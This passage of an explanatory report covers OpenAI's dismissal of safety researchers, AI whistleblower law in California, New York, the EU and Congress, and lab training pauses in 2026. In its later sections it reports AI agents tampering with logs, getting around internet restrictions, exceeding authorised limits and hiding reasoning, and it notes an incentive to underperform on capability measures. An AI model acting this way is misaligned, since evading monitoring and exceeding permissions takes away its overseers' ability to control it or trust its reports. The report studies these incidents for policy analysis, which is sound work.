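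The published note supports less than that. The leaders said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside evaluators and would announce details within weeks. They also agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The researchers had asked each company to avoid making the problem worse, but a company can accept the need for a joint commitment and still carry on as before until its rivals join. The note does not promise new rules on working with outsiders. It says OpenAI will stay "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but this is unlikely to reassure employees who think Wang's mistake was made in good faith.

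### What followed

Former OpenAI employees reacted angrily in public. Mowshowitz quotes one, Girish Sastry, as saying that the company gives vague explanations and expects people to forget. Another, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented. The outsiders had no more evidence than anyone else, so their judgment mainly reflects OpenAI's reputation after the exit agreements and the Aschenbrenner case.

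Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

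The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, managers can fail a concerned employee without punishing anyone, just by continuing as before. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

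In October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot of the promised outside access, in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot is evidence against the fear that OpenAI would cut METR off altogether, but the redactions make it harder to dismiss the fear that OpenAI would narrow what outsiders may see.

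Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR in the same month. It told staff they could share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. OpenAI suspected its researchers of passing on secrets of this kind. A company could reasonably dismiss someone for really leaking such secrets, whatever it thinks of safety research. But Anthropic's staff have a written list of what they may not discuss, and the OpenAI researchers say they had no such clarity.

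### Comparable cases

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had fired someone more senior, a top safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February 2026, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". Nothing in the report suggests that she also wanted slower development.

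The closest parallel outside OpenAI is Google's firing of Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, in February 2021. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had left two months earlier after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. As in the later OpenAI cases, Mitchell was a critic with outside support who was accused of breaching information rules, and the company published few details.

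Google has also punished open protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The firings are relevant to Sofia Liguori's account that colleagues at DeepMind feared for their careers when they opposed military work, but they are weak evidence of how Google would treat someone who asked it to stop training Gemini.

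No similar dismissal of a safety researcher at Anthropic, Meta or xAI appears to have become public. Evan Hubinger was still leading alignment work at Anthropic after he wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic did have a smaller version of OpenAI's contract problem. In mid-2024 a co-founder acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

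By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, some with alarming comments, so signing cannot have been enough to get Wang fired. OpenAI had also endorsed the idea behind the letter. If it punishes safety advocacy at all, it seems to punish something more specific than pessimism, perhaps talking to outsiders about how its models work.

These cases can't show whether safety staff are more likely to be dismissed than other staff. Reporters notice when a company fires a well-known critic, but they rarely hear about a product engineer fired for sending files to a friend. A comparison would require knowing how many people OpenAI has dismissed for mishandling information and what share of them worked on safety.

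### Why colleagues may keep quiet whoever is right

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something permitted because they fear punishment. OpenAI has faced this complaint before. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. His complaint was about control over papers rather than the job insecurity created by the dismissals.

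The dismissals can frighten employees even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because employees know that three respected colleagues lost their jobs but not what those colleagues did wrong. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to discuss a problem with an outside evaluator, and would lose $3 million of unvested equity if OpenAI fired her. She thinks speaking carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal if the company punishes safety advocacy, and a 4 percent chance if it punishes only rule-breaking, because she might cross an unclear line by accident.

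Let *q* be the probability she gives to the first explanation. Her overall chance of dismissal is 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q* percent. If she is certain that OpenAI punishes advocacy, speaking costs her $300,000 on average. The average cost is $210,000 if she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and $120,000 if she believes the company completely. Honest reassurance can therefore remove only part of the deterrent in this example. Removing the rest would take rules clear enough for her to know that she is safe.

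Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that OpenAI would claim to welcome criticism whether or not it did, so its statements alone can't restore trust. The company would need to do something that would hurt it if it were insincere, and he regards clear, good rules on outside contact as an important early test.

The evidence that staff have gone quiet is weak. Korbak says colleagues have told the three of being afraid now to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and the colleagues are unnamed. The lack of public comment from OpenAI staff fits his account, but it also fits ordinary caution about a personnel matter. Some staff still described the internal debates to Mills the following month. If fear has grown, criticism would probably move from signed posts to anonymous interviews like hers.

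Outside evaluation would suffer most if staff kept quiet. On-site evaluators learn what to look for partly from employees, and Wang has said she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". METR's inspection could then be weaker even if OpenAI gave it all the access it promised.

### What would decide between the accounts

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is in OpenAI's records. Dated copies of the written policies would show whether a rule against unapproved messaging or sharing edited proposals existed when Korbak and Balesni acted. The board member and executives whom Balesni says he consulted could say whether they knew what he was doing. Mail logs might show whether Wang opened one sensitive message or many.

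How OpenAI treated other staff would be even more revealing. Its security team questioned people besides these three, and many employees in Silicon Valley presumably use disappearing messages. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if the company found similar conduct among staff who had not campaigned for outside access and only warned them, while the company's account would look much stronger if it fired people in sales or product teams for the same thing.

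It would also help to know who made the decision and when. It would be very damaging to OpenAI if someone had planned to remove the three before their phones were examined, but it would count in the company's favor if the recommendation came from investigators who knew nothing about the argument over monitorability.

OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish a personnel file, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and disclosure could embarrass the researchers too. But Balesni has invited the company to send the three its specific concerns in writing, which would not require it to publish anything. It could also show the file confidentially to an investigator both sides accept. A lawsuit might make some of the records public, as Musk's did with the messages from 2023, and House Democrats will be able to subpoena them starting in January.

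## Whistleblowing channels, the law and their use

Most American whistleblower statutes protect people who report lawbreaking, so staff who object to something legal but possibly catastrophic have had little legal protection. Thirteen current and former lab employees made this complaint in June 2024, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had argued about how it should design its models and how much outsiders should be able to check, but none had publicly accused it of breaking the law.

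### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and risks that nobody else does, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees complain only to the company that may be causing the problem. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law does not help much because it concerns illegal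 activity and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with equity a person has already earned.
2. Current and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
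3. Staff may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The boldest request is that companies tolerate some leaks of confidential information, though the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one exists, and should never release more than necessary. A company could still reasonably worry about who decides that the other routes have failed, since an employee who reported a risk and disliked the answer might think they had.

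The letter's signatories wanted the freedom to tell outsiders why a training run might be dangerous, which matters to people whether or not they favour a pause. They did not ask labs to slow down, and a lab could adopt all four principles and still start a larger training run.

### What the companies offer their staff

The Decoder reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had set up an anonymous integrity hotline. OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy, which describes how staff can report problems and bars retaliation for good-faith reports. Publishing the policy lets outsiders hold the company to its terms, but doesn't show whether staff trust the hotline.

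In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the responsible executive. Reports about that executive's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. That commitment comes close to the first of the "Right to Warn" principles.

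Anthropic's process covered only reports that the company had broken its policy, a limit also found in the law. An employee who thought the policy itself was too weak had no breach to report. She would have had to raise her objection in ordinary conversation with managers, which she could do freely but without the formal protections.

Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that tell employees where to report misconduct, such as bribery or harassment, and forbid retaliation. The codes were not designed for disputes over whether a model is safe to train. The 2024 signatories wanted staff to be free to publish warnings that include confidential information when other routes fail, but none of these company policies allows this.

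### California's SB 53

Many of the people who build frontier models work in California, where the general whistleblower statute protects workers in every industry, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added protections for staff at frontier developers starting January 1, 2026. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

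In January, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. Google, Meta and Anthropic easily exceed the revenue threshold, and their newest models have probably passed the computing threshold too.

SB 53 widens what all employees of these companies can report by giving the companies new legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken one of these rules can tell the authorities,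 and the company may not punish them for doing so. LawAI points out that staff can therefore safely correct their employer's public claims about its framework for the first time, although only by telling the government.

A smaller group, called "covered employees", can report danger even when nobody has broken a rule. They are the people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A broad reading could include everyone in information security, because model theft can count as such an incident. A narrow reading includes only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would probably qualify under either reading, but Jacob Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, might not have qualified.

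*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible for protection. The law does not protect contractors, whom labs often use to test models for dangerous behaviour, or outside evaluators, who may see as much of a model as employees do.

#### How great the danger must be

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack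 or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The threshold concerns the size of the possible harm, which leads to odd results. A near-certain accident that would kill 49 people falls below it if nobody else is hurt and the damage stays under $1 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, which would kill 1,000 on average, involves a large enough harm, but a court would still have to decide whether so small a chance was "material", a term for which the legislature gave no figure. An employee who estimates the risk of extinction at 10 percent also has a large enough harm in mind, but she would need reasons for her estimate that a judge would find reasonable, and the dispute over p(doom) shows how hard it is to agree on such reasons.

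Reports of past incidents raise a similar problem. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking skills. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that qualifies, so an engineer would find it hard to judge before deciding whether to report it.

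#### Where reports go

A covered employee can report a danger to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent organisations such as METR, though the 2024 signatories had asked for a way to report to an organisation of that kind.

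Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The reporting employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors get a quarterly summary, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company does not have to send the summary to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

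According to LawAI, an employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her against retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who correctly uses the channel to report a hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her.

An employee who does have a claim is in a fairly strong position. Once she shows in a lawsuit that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Outsiders raised this question about OpenAI's firings but could not answer it. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal costs.

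California can fine a lab at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity was worth about $1.7 million. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a large lab, so the deterrent comes mainly from the employee's own lawsuit and the documents it might make public.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell workers their rights, which is useful in a fast-growing workforce. It is less certain what happens after a report. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course, and LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law.

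### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's general labour law is better suited to AI staff than the RAISE Act, the state's statute on frontier models, which has no whistleblower section. Section 740 of the labour law covers workers in any industry who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person is enough. Workers must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

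Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also covers more than lawbreaking. Since the start of 2025, it has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. On this point, both states' general laws are broader than California's AI-specific one.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act since August 2, 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects people connected to the whistleblower who might face retaliation at work, such as a spouse at the same company. LawAI considers California's lack of a similar protection for these people a real deterrent to whistleblowing in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

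Under the directive, a person can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public interest. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for something close to this in their fourth principle. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports.

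The report must still concern a breach, which the directive defines broadly to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from development. An employee could therefore argue that starting a training run without adequate safeguards is a breach. The argument is plausible, but no court appears to have tested it, and it is weaker for a model the company never intends to offer in Europe. The EU also has little power to prevent an employer in San Francisco from firing someone there.

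Google DeepMind's main office is in London, outside the EU. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They must reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. Workers qualify most easily when they tell their employer, and the conditions for telling the press are much stricter. DeepMind's London staff may therefore be better protected than many of their colleagues in California if they warn about a legal training run.

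### The federal bill

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that Congress has tended to protect workers one industry at a time, usually after a scandal. The collapse of Enron led to protections for staff who report fraud at listed companies, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger ones. Federal employees can already report a substantial and specific danger even when no law has been broken, but employees of private AI companies generally cannot rely on that rule.

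In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would change this. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes breaking federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that the development, deployment or use of AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Because the definition includes development, it covers training runs as well as finished products. As LawAI notes, the bill would fill the main gap in California's general statute.

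The bill would also protect staff who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over a security memo of this kind. Had the bill been law, he could have argued that the memo was a protected disclosure, and the company would have had to answer in a legal proceeding instead of in press statements.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so a pretraining engineer would have the same protection as an alignment researcher. They could take concerns to Congress, a regulator, the Justice Department or their own superiors. A worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. Companies could not use a contract signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration. AIWI welcomes that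 provision and supports the bill, but wants it to protect more kinds of people.

Sayidali and her colleagues, who include AIWI's founder Karl Koch, use the Hugging Face break-in to show why the danger rule matters. They imagine an employee who foresaw the accident and warned the government, and say it is unclear whether she would have had any protection. The example proved less hypothetical than it looked in August. Constantin reports that the two OpenAI employees whose early warnings feature in the House Democrats' letter took them to executives. If they had gone to Congress instead, the bill would probably have covered them.

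The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has poor prospects in the short run. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill. They had to address it to the chairman of the health, education and labour committee, because the bill had gone there rather than to Judiciary. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

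In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5 (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Negotiations over the defence bill were continuing at the start of December, with much of the attention on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Grassley's bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

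A broader federal law could also affect California's protections. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was later reworking the pair's FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The scope of the override could determine whether employees keep SB 53's anonymous channel alongside any new federal rights or lose it.

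### A researcher who wants the next run stopped

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps prepare pretraining runs at a large frontier developer. She has seen the current model hide its reasoning in internal tests, and she thinks nobody will be able to supervise its successor. She wants the company to cancel the next run. The company has followed its safety framework, made all required reports and told no lies. She tells her manager, but nothing changes, and she considers telling a government official.

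| Rules | Must someone have broken a law? | Would they protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| **California's general law** | Yes | No |
| **SB 53, on danger** | No, but the danger must be catastrophic | Only if her job makes her a covered employee |
| **New York's labour law** | No | Probably, if she worked in New York |
| **EU law** | Yes, or defeated the purpose of the rules | Only if the run arguably breaches the AI Act and EU employment rules apply to her |
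| **British law** | No | Probably, for a report to her employer, if she worked in London |
| **The federal bill** | No | Probably, if Congress passed it |

Her best hope in California is that a court reads "covered employee" broadly. Her claim would be much stronger if she had also helped assess the risks of the run. A colleague who had only read her notes might know as much but have no protection.

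Where the legal test is danger, an employee's evidence matters as much as her job. The belief that more capable AI might escape control is public and general, and thousands of people who have never seen the model share it. Records of a model evading a particular monitor, with a plan to train a stronger model using the same method, come much closer to showing a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues argue that American courts have not required an impending catastrophe under the federal version of this test. But those cases concerned federal employees, and judges would have to decide how the test applies to a model that does not exist yet.

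An employee who wants development to pause might do better to report that the company has broken its own commitments. Large developers in California must follow their published frameworks, so if a framework says the company will not train beyond some level of capability without certain safeguards, going ahead without them breaks the law, and any employee can report it. But the company writes the framework. A firm commitment to pause gives staff something to enforce, while vague wording, or a clause that lets the company relax its rules when a rival does, gives them much less. If the company removes a commitment from its framework, staff lose a ground on which they could safely report it.

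Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that employees of listed companies can also report suspected securities fraud or breaches of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules under the law passed after the Enron scandal. Anthropic's staff could use this route after the company listed its shares in autumn 2026. Anthropic told investors it was confident that its safety work would keep the risk manageable. An employee with evidence that its leaders did not believe this could tell the SEC that the company was misleading investors. She would have a weak case if they did believe it and she only disagreed, and her real concern would have little to do with shareholders.

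Whistleblower protection would only help an employee keep her job or win compensation for losing it. It would not cancel the training run she objects to, and an official who fully agreed with her report might still have no power to intervene. If she wants a halt, her report could help by starting an investigation, persuading lawmakers or revealing a breach that a regulator could act on.

### The record of use

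In the best-known formal complaint about a frontier lab, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment and exit agreements. Their letter, which The Washington Post published in July 2024, alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, and it applies to private companies too.

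The people who filed the complaint could therefore point to a rule that the company may have broken, unlike the researcher in the example. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and said it had already changed its exit process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over the complaint. The complaint also reached Grassley's office, and he later cited restrictive agreements at AI companies as a reason for his bill.

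In September 2024, four insiders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: William Saunders and Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was a specific, firsthand claim that a security audit could have confirmed or refuted.

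All four had left the companies they described, and Toner had been a director, not an employee. Former staff also testified before the New York City Council in October 2026. For current lab employees, legal protection could depend on where such a hearing is held. New York's labour law includes elected local bodies among those to which employees can report a danger. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony to a public inquiry only if it concerns suspected lawbreaking, and SB 53 does not list city councils among the recipients for reports of catastrophic risk. If Congress hears from current staff next year, as Representative Greg Casar has urged, many of them would have to work out such details with a lawyer because there is no federal law.

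It is less certain whether SB 53 protects the three dismissed OpenAI researchers. The House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers", which describes them well enough in ordinary speech but doesn't settle their legal status. Mikita Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. The law may cover those discussions if they concerned a catastrophic danger and he had reasonable cause to see one. It would be harder to apply to his conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. No public complaint or ruling under SB 53's employee provisions seems to have emerged yet, so nobody knows how a judge would apply them.

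That silence supports only limited conclusions. The law is less than a year old, and employment cases often take longer than that to reach a ruling. Successful use of an internal channel leaves no public trace, since the report is anonymous and the summaries go to the board. Staff may also have found it simpler to sign an open letter or talk to a reporter, even though neither has the protections of a formal report.

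The number of public cases also depends on how many people have serious concerns and how many of them are willing to report outside the company. Suppose 40 people at one company have a serious concern and a quarter of them tell a regulator, while 400 people at another company do but only one in 40 tells a regulator. Regulators would receive 10 reports from each company. If one report in ten becomes public, outsiders see a single case at each, although ten times as many people are concerned at the second company and its staff are far more reluctant to report. A rise in cases would also be ambiguous, because better legal protection could increase reporting even if people were no more worried than before.

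In the cases so far, staff have used official channels to complain about exit agreements and lax access controls, which are specific, documented and fairly easy for a regulator or senator to understand. Calls to stop training have instead appeared in interviews, posts and resignations. This may be because few staff hold that view, or because those who do have little to gain from the formal channels.

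Better data should be available from January 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports received from covered employees. It should show whether anyone has used the new channel for reporting to the state. It won't include complaints that stayed inside a company, and it may be too general to show how many people wanted a training run stopped.

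## What the companies did

Outsiders see little of formal reports, but they can see at least some of what the companies train and release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs and held back models, and Anthropic also withdrew a promise to pause. If staff objections influence the labs, the effect is most likely to show in these decisions.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei kept the model in internal testing because he didn't want to trigger a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei said in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

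In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, with safeguards that had to be ready first. The company loosened the policy over time. It had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy contained thresholds for the fourth level.

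In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the two-lab game, in which a lab that pauses alone loses its customers and still faces most of the danger. For staff who want training to stop, the change was a clear setback. It may also have removed a safe ground for reporting the company under California's SB 53.

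Anthropic still held models back. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later said this had probably lost it much of a lead of several months. By this account, the delay to the release began in the same month that the company gave up a promise about development.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

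After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI said on August 18 that it soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it better isolated its training systems, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training.

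Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work then continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restarted the big run on August 28, once the run met the new security requirements. The company complained of great cost, and outside experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting lost research time.

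The pause also delayed Astra's release. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. It also halted some internal work on Astra. In September it gave the model first to a small group that included the US government and selected cybersecurity companies. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face".

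OpenAI's next, broader pause came after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions in late September and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced when it resumed, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause lasted days or weeks. Of all the steps in 2026, this one came closest to what advocates of a pause want, because OpenAI stopped alone and made restarting depend on a condition, though OpenAI itself decided whether it had met that condition.

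Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced. The decision did not by itself halt training.

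### Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks

Anthropic had accidents too. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. In October it told investors that a mistake with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that it had found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards.

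According to Anthropic's August 31 account, the pause in those environments lasted several weeks. It delayed one part of training while the rest continued. Many worried staff think the danger comes from reinforcement learning, so the company was at least working on the right problem, but it did not meet the demands of those who wanted the next model cancelled.

### Prediction accuracy as a speed limit

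In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, and he had signed the July open letter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On November 22 he proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

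A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the usual definition is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores mean better predictions, so the agreed limit would be a minimum score for new models. A company can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so it could stop a run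 just before the model reached the limit.

OpenAI's published perplexity scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these scores must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Any agreement would have to specify the scale and the test text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check, and that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between labs. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently, so averages per token aren't directly comparable between models.

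A more serious weakness is that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A lab could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to produce a much more dangerous model with the same score. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and the proposal would depend heavily on them. A lab close to the limit would also want its model to look worse at prediction than it was, the opposite of what companies want on an ordinary benchmark, and an auditor would have to catch deliberate underperformance.

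Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A limit at the level of today's best models would require labs that accepted it to pause until monitoring improved, while a limit far beyond that level would change nothing for some time. Until someone chooses a number, people who want training to stop and people who want it to continue can both support the idea.

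### The announcements of November 30

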